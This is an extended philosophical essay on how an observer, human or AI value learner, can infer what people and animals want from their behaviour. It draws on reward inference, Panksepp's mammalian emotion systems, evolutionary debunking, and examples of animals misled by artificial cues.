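In his example, Miriam is considering a flu vaccination. The numbers here are invented. She values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0. She thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 15% to 5%, so its impact is −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1. If she values the injection itself at −0.3, because it makes her arm sore, being vaccinated is worth 0.7 to her and she books an appointment. De Font-Reaulx points out that software which infers rewards from choices could easily conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding. It would then have no way to infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

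This is an improvement for someone who already knows the basic values, which the formula takes as given in the term r(o). Suppose an evening slice is worth 0.4 to the cake eater. She might value its sweetness at 0.4 for its own sake, or she might get nothing from sweetness and value the slice because it makes her feel looked after, as her grandmother did. Knowing her beliefs and watching her choose among other sweet or comforting things may help an observer separate these two explanations. It won't show whether the pull of the cake is one of her values at all or an interference with them.

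The formula also doesn't rule out the negated account. If we reverse the sign of every r, every V changes sign too, so a Miriam who wants the flu and always picks the option she values least would book the same appointment.

De Font-Reaulx quotes a passage in which David Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to keep his health, and he wants that because sickness is painful. If you ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. Hume's example shows that explanations of this kind end in basic wants that we can't explain by further wants. To predict what a stranger wants, we also have to assume that his basic wants are about the same as ours, and common ancestry is a sensible reason to expect that. But common ancestry only gives us reason to expect similarity, so an observer who has misread her own basic wants will misread the stranger's in the same way.

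De Font-Reaulx raises but doesn't settle a case where knowing a person's basic values isn't enough. A man smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking is harmless. A helper who knew the man's basic values and beliefs would still have to decide whether to serve what the man wants now or what he would want if he knew that smoking is harmful.

### Seven systems in the mammalian brain

Neuroscience might identify the basic wants directly. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) is an early proposal of this kind. An AI system that learns human values by observation has to start with some rough idea of them, and a better starting point would let it learn from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes. Their example of such a mistake is a household robot that cooks the family dog for its nutritional value.

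They suggest dividing human values informally into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. The robot would start with the mammalian part and learn the rest. They don't claim that human values are just mammalian ones, but they think many apparent conflicts between people may come from the other two parts. For example, one friend might insist on Indian food and another on Italian, but if the first really wants spice and the second wants noodles, they can go to a Thai restaurant.

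For the mammalian part, Sarma and Hay use a list of brain systems by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who wrote the systems' names in capitals to distinguish them from everyday emotions. Their summaries already include a good deal about what animals like and want.

| System | Typical behaviour | Likes and wants in Sarma and Hay's description |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Exploring, looking for food or shelter | The animal is after something it needs |
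| RAGE | Attacking a particular threat | Usually unpleasant, but victory can feel glorious |
| FEAR | Freezing, then perhaps fleeing | A state the animal "would prefer not to be in" |
| LUST | Courtship and mating | Can feel bad without satisfaction |
| CARE | Tenderness, especially to offspring | Can feel profoundly good |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Distress at separation | Psychological pain that drives animals toward company |
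| PLAY | Lighthearted mock fighting | Feels good |

A follow-up paper, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), calls the seven "internal reward systems shared by all mammals". The people who wrote this list had already decided that mammals want to escape fear, so a program that starts from the list doesn't have to discover it.

*Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (Panksepp, 2011) gives five good lines of evidence that humans share basic emotional systems with other mammals. Electrical stimulation of regions deep in the brain sets off each of seven kinds of emotional behaviour. These regions correspond across species, so stimulating the FEAR system produces similar responses in rats, cats and primates. The behaviours survive if surgeons remove the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, early in an animal's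 life. Animals also learn to seek out or avoid the stimulation. Finally, people who receive comparable stimulation report comparable feelings.

The fourth line of evidence matters most in deciding what an animal wants. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* describes how Panksepp, as a student, used electrodes to produce two sorts of attack in rats. The rats would work to switch off the current that made them attack other rats in a rage, but would work to switch on the current that made them quietly bite a mouse. He took this to show that the rats experienced the two attacks differently. Researchers later linked the quiet attack to the SEEKING system.

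This inference assumes that rats work to get what they like and avoid what they dislike. Few people will object to that assumption for a rat with an electrode in its brain, and the human reports give it some independent support. It is less reliable as a general test of wants. Panksepp also cites the many studies of addiction to morphine and stimulants as evidence that similar chemistry makes things rewarding in animals and people. Addicts work to get morphine, but some sincerely say that they want to stop.

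In *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, Paul and Mendl (2025) define a reward as "anything for which an animal will work" and openly present the definition as a stipulation that makes experiments possible. They don't claim that it captures everything people mean by emotion, or that the animal feels anything. By this definition, the cake is a reward if the cake eater will walk to the bakery for it, but the definition can't serve as evidence that she wants the cake in any richer sense.

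Researchers have also disputed the systems themselves. Joseph LeDoux prefers to speak of "survival circuits", which detect and respond to challenges such as danger and hunger. He and Richard Brown argue that a state isn't an emotion unless the creature has an abstract representation of itself. The commentary *The Affective Core of the Self* argues that this goes too far. Edmund Rolls, in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, denies that there are a few basic emotions and classifies emotions by the rewards and punishments that produce them. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, report Lisa Feldman Barrett's suggestion that much of the older research rests on questionable interpretations and unreliable methods. They call for a programme to replicate the findings that matter most for human values before anyone builds them into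 AI systems.

The framework is still in use, for instance in *Affect before diagnosis*, a 2026 paper on psychiatry. According to *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear*, most researchers now accept that animals have emotions, meaning bodily reactions that prepare them to act, and disagree mainly about whether animals have feelings. That disagreement matters for animal welfare, but less for a robot that only needs to predict that a dog will run from fireworks.

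Even an undisputed list of emotional systems wouldn't settle most of the cake eater's case. Panksepp puts hunger and the pleasures of taste in separate categories from the seven emotional systems, so a program that started with only the seven would have no information about her liking for sweet things. A fuller list still wouldn't show which systems to serve. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) discusses the mammalian proposal and adds that, if we could infer human reward functions, we might keep the relevant ones and discard aggression and the pursuit of power. That choice seems sensible, but it relies on a standard that doesn't come from shared ancestry, because RAGE is as old and as widely shared among mammals as CARE.

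Sarma and Hay propose testing their idea by having a program infer goals from videos of people and of other mammals, then comparing the results. But the program would need an assumption about how a dog's goals produce its behaviour. If it used the same assumption for people, some of the similarity it found might come from that assumption.

### How much people want things

Two people can want the same things but differ in how strongly they want them. An economist assessing a sugar tax may have to weigh the cake eater's lost pleasure against a neighbour's better health, but can't do so with economists' standard theory of choice. Doubling every number in the cake eater's utility function leaves her choices unchanged, so the economist can't tell from those choices whether her loss is larger than her neighbour's gain.

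Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman's hypothesis that natural selection has made humans "a population of hyper-similar individuals". If so, someone who imagines herself in another person's place will correctly judge what that person wants and roughly how strongly they feel about it.

Schulz reconstructs the argument as an analogy between utility functions and livers. A healthy human liver produces a certain enzyme at around 30 units per litre, because selection favoured livers that worked well and one level works best. Humans are also closely related, differing genetically by about 0.1%, so even traits that were not under selection should be much alike. How people evaluate things affects what they do, and therefore their fitness, so the scale on which they evaluate should also be similar, even if they want different things.

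Schulz finds this inference too quick. Broad similarity can leave differences that matter. Most leaves on a sugar maple are about 4.5 inches across, but some are 3 and others 6. Several scales may also work equally well, in which case selection wouldn't favour one over the others. Tibetan highlanders, for example, produce haemoglobin differently from other people. Human minds also evolved to learn from culture. If people learn from those around them how strongly to want things, their common ancestry doesn't show that they all learned the same thing.

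He then tries to rebuild the argument on the joint evolution of genes, culture and technology, counting stories, songs and writing as technology. A scale needs a zero and a unit, and people can learn both from stories. A child told that pain is unavoidable learns a different zero from one told to expect a life without it. Buddhist teachings recommend restraint, while the biblical Jacob tears his clothes in grief and refuses comfort. The same stories often contain useful advice about farming or treating others well, so a scale can spread by accident along with the advice.

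Schulz illustrates this with a simulation. Ten families settle an area, each with a random farming method and a random utility scale, both numbered out of 100. The family whose method is closest to the best one supplies the society's founding myth, which includes that family's scale. Better farmers have more surviving children. Each child starts with her parents' method and scale, with small random changes, and then moves toward the myth. The scales have no effect on anyone's success, but each society still converges on a narrow range of scales. In one run the range was 70 to 80, and in another it was 25 to 35.

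The range is narrower when people pay more attention to the myth's scale. Suppose the random changes have a standard deviation of one point. If children then move halfway to the myth's scale, a family line's typical distance from it settles at about 0.6 points. If they move a tenth of the way, it settles at about 2 points, and if they move a hundredth of the way, about 7. These figures ignore differences in family size, but they show why Schulz finds that variation stays low until people pay almost no attention to the scale.

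The convergence follows from the assumption that people adopt the myth's scale, so the simulation isn't evidence that they do. Schulz claims only that comparisons are sometimes possible, more often within a culture than across cultures. He also warns that a company or government could supply the stories, and so make people more or less satisfied with what they have.

He grants that people may learn from their culture only how to express their evaluations, not how intense to make them. A woman who grew up with the story of Jacob may grieve more deeply than a Stoic's daughter, or she may only express her grief more loudly. Watching them at a funeral wouldn't tell us which, since his argument assumes that the scales themselves barely show in behaviour.

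## Whether consistent judgement across cases can supply the premise

The behaviour of one woman at a funeral or a cake shop can be interpreted in too many ways, so a researcher might hope to learn more from many cases. The researcher could judge many evolved creatures by one rule and see what they tend to want. The bridge premise would then rest on ordinary induction, and the human craving for sugar would be the next case to which it applied.

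The most useful cases to collect are animals misled by something artificial or fraudulent, because their behaviour no longer produces the result for which selection favoured it.

### Turtles, warblers and beetles

Sea turtles usually hatch at night and crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is normally the sea. If there is a road behind the beach, many crawl toward the street lights instead and die of exhaustion or are run over. Reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed their own eggs out of the nest, and keep feeding it even when it is several times their size.

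*Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes six male jewel beetles in Western Australia that tried to mate with beer bottles. They stayed on the bottles until someone pulled them off, and ants attacked one of them. Gwynne and Rentz suggest that the beetles responded to the colour of the glass and to light reflecting off its small bumps, which resembled light reflecting off a beetle's pitted back. A wine bottle of a different shade of brown attracted none of them.

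An observer can say of each animal that it wants what it does, or that it wants the ancestral target and has missed.

| Animal | If it wants what it does | If it wants the ancestral target |
|---|---|---|
| Turtle hatchling | It wants bright light and is heading for some | It wants the sea and is going the wrong way |
| Reed warbler | It wants to fill the open mouth in its nest | It wants to raise its own young |
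| Jewel beetle | It wants something brown, glossy and bumpy | It wants a female |

Most people would carry the turtle hatchling to the water, and they'd probably be right to. But they would be helping it survive, and a turtle can need that without wanting anything.

People who write about the beetles use both labels, sometimes on the same page. *This beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences* (Van Den Berg, 2021) mentions the males' "drive to mate with a beer bottle" in a caption and says nearby that they "mistakenly mate with bottles". In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, one of the two entomologists calls the behaviour "a clear mating error". He explains that an occasional mistake does a male little harm because sperm takes little to produce, whereas a female puts much more into reproduction. This explanation is about offspring, so it shows that the behaviour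 is bad for the beetle's fitness but leaves open whether the beetle is failing to get what it wants.

The beetle's response to the wine bottle doesn't settle what it wants either. It may want things of a certain colour and gloss, or it may want a female and recognise her by colour and gloss. As with the frog that snaps at flies, further experiments would show more exactly what triggers the behaviour without favouring either description.

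### Ten animals and two rules

An invented example shows how this affects the induction. Nora and Tom are zoologists who have studied the same ten misled animals and agree on every fact about them. Nora says that an animal wants what it does if it carries on when it is free to leave. Nine of the ten do. Tom says that an animal wants what it does only if doing it harms neither its survival nor its chances of breeding, and that otherwise it wants the ancestral target. Two of the ten pass Tom's test. One is a gull chick that loses only a few seconds by pecking at a painted stick.

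Let θ be the share of evolved creatures that want what they do. Suppose Nora and Tom both start with a uniform prior, treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If s of the first n cases want what they do, the probability that the next one does is:

∫₀¹ θ^(s+1) (1 − θ)^(n−s) dθ / ∫₀¹ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) dθ = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

The next case is the human craving for sugar. From the same biology and mathematics, Nora gives a probability of 10/12, or about 0.83, that people with the craving want the sugar, while Tom gives 3/12, or 0.25.

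Collecting more animals doesn't bring them together. If the proportions stay the same, both become more confident and the gap widens.

| Animals studied | Nora's probability | Tom's probability | Someone who gives both rules equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The last column shows a colleague who can't decide between the rules. She stays near 0.55 however many animals she studies, because Nora and Tom expect the same facts about every animal, so studying them can't give her a reason to trust one rule over the other.

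The calculation generously treats a human craving as a random draw from the same population as a beetle. A more cautious model would give the animals less influence on both answers, but it wouldn't help anyone choose a rule. Nora and Tom could also apply their rules directly to the cake eater, without using the ten animals. Nora would check whether the cake eater can walk past the bakery, and Tom would check how a nightly slice affects her life expectancy and the number of children she has.

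### Selection behind good motives and bad ones

Nora and Tom at least apply their rules to everything. In ordinary argument, people tend to mention a motive's evolutionary origin when they want to discount the motive, and omit it when they approve. For example, they may call hostility to outsiders "tribal" and left over from the savannah. Love for one's children evolved too, but few parents see that as a reason to doubt it.

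Philosophers study this as evolutionary debunking. The best-known argument, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006), is against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them, even on reflection. Street begins with judgements that people in very different cultures accept, for example that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that someone who has treated us well deserves good treatment in return. Hardly anyone accepts the opposite judgements, such as that a person's altruism is a reason to punish him. Selection explains this pattern well, because creatures that lived by the opposite judgements would have left few descendants.

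Selection influences our judgements indirectly. A bird feels some pull toward feeding its chicks, and selection shaped pulls of this kind long before anyone could state a judgement. People can reflect on such a pull and reject it. Still, if humans had evolved more like lions, males would often have felt that they should kill another male's offspring, and the mothers would not have resented them for long. Street infers that our considered judgements would have been very different too.

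A realist then has to explain how selection relates to the truth about value. If there is no relation, our evolved judgements could match the truth only by extraordinary luck. We could try to correct them by careful reflection, but reflection consists of testing some value judgements against others, and selection has influenced them all. Street compares this to sorting contaminated material with contaminated tools.

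Suppose instead that natural selection and the truth about value are related, because ancestors who grasped that truth did better as a result. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks there is a simpler and better explanation. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their children tended to care for them, and so had more surviving children, whether or not the judgement was true. The realist must therefore accept either a poor scientific explanation or the conclusion that most of our value judgements are probably mistaken. Street concludes that we should keep the judgements and give up realism, and that value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things.

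In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation are flawed and that realists can therefore resist the dilemma.

Even if the dilemma succeeds, it doesn't show that the cake eater is wrong about wanting cake, because what she wants clearly does depend on her attitudes. But it is relevant to the selective use of origins. Street objects to the tracking account partly because people have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Many people now think that being an outsider is no reason for worse treatment, so a realist can hardly say that people evolved to see it as a reason because it is one. The simpler explanation is that people with the tendency directed their help to relatives and to those likely to return it. Much the same explanation applies to love for one's children.

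A father might spend his savings on his daughter's school and also campaign to keep refugee children out of it. His love for his daughter and his hostility to the refugees both evolved, both still move him, and he may sincerely defend both. An observer who says that he wants his daughter to do well, but that the campaign is an ancient reflex, needs a principle other than evolutionary origin for treating the two motives differently.

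Several principles could do so. The observer might count only motives that the father would endorse on reflection, though he may endorse the hostility. She might discount whichever motive is now maladaptive, as *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* recommends, but that requires the premise that what is maladaptive is mistaken. Or she might discount the hostility because it harms other people's children. That is an excellent reason not to help with his campaign, but he could still want it to succeed. "Discounting" a motive can mean denying that it is a want, or admitting that it is one and refusing to serve it.

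### A helper that debunks

Dale and Saad ask how debunking arguments would affect an AI system built to serve human preferences. They explain debunking with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. If you discover that a pill made you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, you lose your reason for holding the belief, though you haven't learned that it is false. A global debunking argument undermines all our values of some kind, such as moral ones, in this way, and a local argument undermines a few.

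Even if such a system tries only to give people what they want, wherever the wants came from, it may still have to assess debunking arguments for them. Dale and Saad argue that people may want their helper to take the best evidence into account, including evidence about where their values came from, and may also want to defer to experts who would do so.

It would then have to debunk selectively, and it could make serious mistakes. Dale and Saad warn that if its makers train it to accept plausible arguments against favouring one's own group, it might go on to drop warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family. In the father's case, it would discount his hostility to the refugees and then his concern for his daughter as well.

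The system also could not easily learn the right principle by watching people. To infer the values that guide good responses to debunking arguments, it would need somebody to assemble a large set of responses that everyone agreed were good, and the experts disagree. Dale and Saad therefore prefer systems that change their values too little over systems that change them too much. People can correct an outdated value later, but a powerful system that wrongly abandons a value might leave nobody able to correct anything.

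They suggest a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, perhaps including a utilitarian and a defender of common-sense morality. It would act only when its members largely agree. They hope that an argument that misleads one member won't mislead the rest. They accept that the method suits cases where doing nothing is fairly safe, which excludes driving on a motorway. If the members had all learned the same human habit of crediting love and discounting hostility, their agreement would mean little, as with the cake eater's neighbours.

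### Whether belief in utilitarianism escapes

The most developed dispute about selective debunking concerns utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. Peter Singer, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Joshua Greene have each argued that natural selection undermines rival moral views more than it undermines utilitarianism. A creature that cared as much about strangers as about its own young would leave fewer descendants, so selection seems unable to explain why anyone believes in complete impartiality.

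The philosopher Guy Kahane raised two objections. The first is that utilitarians need an account of well-being, and selection easily explains why people think pain is bad for them. If that explanation discredits the belief, utilitarians have nothing left to maximise. The second is that impartial concern is a reasoned extension of the concern for relatives and neighbours that selection favoured, so if that narrower concern is suspect, impartial concern is too.

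Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, answer the objection about well-being with arithmetic. A woman can electrocute one person to save two others from the same treatment. Utilitarianism gives this option a score of 25 and refusing a score of 5, while a rival theory that forbids using people in this way gives the reverse. After hearing the debunking arguments, she is 70% confident of utilitarianism and 30% confident of the rival. If pain doesn't matter, both theories give both options 15. Let c be her confidence that pain is bad. The expected score of electrocuting then exceeds that of refusing by:

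c × (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20) = 8c

Doubts about whether pain is bad shrink this difference but can't reverse it. At c = 0.3, the scores are 16.2 and 13.8. Since no debunking argument should reduce c to zero, she should still follow utilitarianism.

The result is less stable if the rival theory also forbids harmless electrocution without consent. Suppose it gives 10 to electrocuting and 20 to refusing even when pain doesn't matter. The difference is then 8c − 3(1 − c), or 11c − 3, which is negative when c is below 3/11, about 27%. Mogensen and MacAskill acknowledge that the outcome in such cases depends heavily on the numbers.

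They accept the objection about reasoned extension, but argue that rival theories stay closer to the judgements that selection favoured, so we should lose more confidence in those theories than in utilitarianism. This is plausible, but it assumes that we can compare how far two theories have moved from the evolved judgements they started from.

Mogensen and MacAskill's treatment of one odd theory matters more for inferring wants. If debunking removes our reasons for thinking that pain is bad, perhaps we should take more seriously the view that pain is good, which selection certainly didn't encourage. They reply that this view had almost no plausibility to begin with. They add that a utilitarian who thought pain good and pleasure bad would recommend the opposite of what an ordinary utilitarian does, so equal confidence in the two cancels out. Someone with 38% confidence in the ordinary version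 and 2% in the reversed one should therefore act as if she had 36% in the ordinary version and 4% in a theory that ranks all options equally.

If she had divided the 40% equally, the two versions would have cancelled completely and she would have had no guidance from utilitarianism. So the reply works only for someone who already thinks pain is much more likely to be bad than good, and by hypothesis she can't have got that belief from selection.

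### Charity, the intentional stance and reflective equilibrium

A general philosophical principle for interpreting other minds might tell us which evolved motives to credit. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could come to understand a speaker when she starts out knowing neither what his words mean nor what he believes. His answer was the principle of charity, which says she should assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent and mostly true, as far as she can judge. If he says the same word whenever it starts to rain, she assumes that he has noticed the rain and takes the word to be about it. Davidson later extended charity to what people value.

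Charity supports two readings of the cake eater. An interpreter who wants to portray her as rationally as possible should say that she wants to make a resolution every morning and eat cake every evening, so she never makes a mistake. An interpreter who wants to give her the most sensible desires will say that she wants to be healthy and keeps lapsing. Charity doesn't settle how much irrationality to accept in return for more sensible desires. What seems sensible also depends on the interpreter's own values, so interpreters may disagree. For example, a charitable interpreter who finds hostility to refugees senseless will credit the father's love and treat his campaign as a lapse.

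Dennett's intentional stance is related to the principle of charity. The observer works out which beliefs and desires a creature ought to have, given its needs and surroundings, and predicts that it will act on them rationally. The observer starts with desires such as those for food, comfort, survival and the absence of pain. In a 1983 article, Dennett used this approach to defend biologists against Gould and Lewontin's complaint that they too readily assume traits are useful. He argued that assuming an animal is well designed is like assuming a person is rational. Researchers can test the predictions that follow from either assumption and learn from the ones that fail.

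The hatchlings show how well this can work. A biologist who assumes that they are good at reaching the sea will ask how they manage it in the dark, and their trouble with street lights suggests that they rely on brightness. But she assumed that they were trying to reach the sea, so the experiment can't confirm it. Dennett would have accepted this, because on his view, if two interpretations of a creature predict its behaviour equally well, there may be no further fact about which is correct. That seems acceptable for a turtle, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to serve the cake eater a slice, particularly as cake provides food and comfort now and may bring pain later.

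In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described reflective equilibrium, a method of moving back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases, revising either until they fit together. The method doesn't start by assuming rationality. Nora might notice that, by her rule, the beetle wants to stay on the bottle while ants bite him, and add an exception for animals that can't stop what they're doing. Tom might notice that his rule implies that a couple who use contraception because they don't want children don't really want sex, and change it at once. Both would end up with better rules.

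They might even end up with the same rule, though the method doesn't guarantee it. Street agrees that reflective equilibrium is the only method we have in ethics, and her remark about contaminated tools is a warning to realists who use it. The warning applies less strongly to judgements about wants, because it depends on the judgements having no connection with the truth, and nobody has given us reason to think this about the judgement that thirsty people want water.

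### Reversing every creature at once

Reversing both a person's reward function and her planner leaves her behaviour unchanged. Suppose an observer does this to every creature, replacing each planner p and reward function R with −p and −R. On the new account, thirsty people want to stay thirsty, the warbler wants the chick to starve and the beetle dislikes the bottle. Each creature's planner pursues whatever the creature wants least, so they all behave as before.

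The reversed account is exactly as consistent as the original. If a human's reward function was close to a chimpanzee's in the original, it still is in the reversed account, because the distance between −R₁ and −R₂ equals the distance between R₁ and R₂. If 95 species out of 100 wanted things that correlated with fitness, the reversed account says that those 95 want to avoid them. A researcher who tests each judgement against all the others will find no more conflicts in the reversed account than in the original.

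These creatures differ from the ones Street imagines with the opposite values, which would run off cliffs and attack their young. Street assumes, as she says in a note, that a creature's judgements motivate it to act accordingly, so her example changes the values but keeps the planner fixed. When both change, the creatures avoid cliffs, and there is no harmful behaviour for selection to remove.

Davidson and Dennett would both reject the reversed account, on which every creature always acts against its own wants, because they assume from the start that creatures are mostly rational. Reflective equilibrium alone doesn't rule the account out. A community whose first judgements about wants were all reversed could revise them as carefully as Rawls recommends and reach an equilibrium in which they were still reversed.

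Consistency still rules out most combinations of readings. If an observer could read each of ten species either normally, as pursuing what it wants, or in reverse, as pursuing the opposite, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Most of them are absurd, such as those in which chimpanzees pursue what they want while humans, with very similar brains, pursue the opposite. Requiring the same reading for all ten species leaves only two combinations, all normal or all reversed, and further consistency cannot decide between them.

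### What one anchor can do

A single judgement from outside the system would decide between them. The best candidate is that whoever feels pain usually doesn't want it, though some people enjoy very hot chillies. Armstrong's *Is my result wrong* relies on shared human assumptions, and this must be among the most widely held of them.

Street's discussion of pain shows that the status of the assumption that creatures want to avoid pain depends on how we define pain. If pain is a sensation that a creature feels moved to avoid or stop, the assumption is true by definition, but we can't call the beetle's reaction to an ant bite pain until we know that the beetle is moved in this way. If pain is instead a certain sort of sensation, which creatures could in principle like, the assumption is a factual claim that could be false. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they have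 the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them.

The factual version is more useful for interpreting animals, because we can look for pain by checking for injuries and for nerves like ours. The evidence that pain is unwanted comes mostly from introspection, as with the headache and the aspirin. Because other people and animals resemble us, we assume, not recklessly, that they don't want pain either.

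With this anchor, the many cases become evidence. If pain is unwanted, we know one want in each of many species independently of what the animals do about it, and we can check whether their planners produce behaviour that satisfies it. Suppose animals in all ten species pull away from what hurts them. If behaviour had nothing to do with wants, and each species had an even chance of pulling away, this would happen once in 1,024 times. So planners probably do produce behaviour that satisfies wants. A researcher can then use that finding to infer wants she doesn't know yet, such as a thirsty animal's want for water. She has a bridge premise, and she hasn't assumed the answer about thirst to get it.

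The finding rules out several accounts of the cake eater, as long as her planner works in roughly the same way for cake as for a hot stove.

| Account of the cake eater | With the anchor and consistency |
|---|---|
| She wants to be ill and pursues what she wants least | Excluded, since the same planner would keep her hand on the stove if she wanted it off |
| She wants nothing | Excluded, since she wants pain to stop |
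| She would do the same whatever she wanted | Very unlikely, since creatures so regularly avoid what hurts |
| She wants health and has a bias toward the present | Survives |
| She wants whatever she does at the time, and never errs | Survives |
| She wants the cake and enjoys making resolutions | Survives |
| An uneaten slice makes her miserable | Survives |

The surviving accounts all imply that she doesn't want to be in pain, so the anchor can't decide between them. It can't decide between Nora's and Tom's accounts either. If ant bites hurt the beetle, Nora can say he must want the bottle very much to put up with them, and Tom can say he is after a female and is suffering for his mistake. Their probabilities for the craving for sugar stay at 0.83 and 0.25. Similarly, the anchor implies that the refugee children don't want to suffer, but it doesn't settle whether the father really wants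 to keep them out.

More specific anchors would narrow the possibilities further, but people disagree about them more. Suppose a filling would cause a man 3 units of pain today, and leaving the tooth alone would cause him 5 units next week. He gives next week's pain half weight, so he counts it as 2.5 and cancels the appointment. One observer says he wants less pain overall and has a bias toward the present. Another says he cares half as much about next week's pain and has made no mistake. Both agree that pain is unwanted, and each could apply their own interpretation of impatience consistently to every species.

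To choose between them, we would need to add something like "people want to avoid next week's pain as much as today's". Many people would accept this on reflection, perhaps including the man with the tooth. Anyone who accepts it, and extends it from pain to health and pleasure, can call the evening slice a mistake if the later harm outweighs the pleasure now. Someone who rejects it can still accept everything biologists have found about pain, impatience and sugar.
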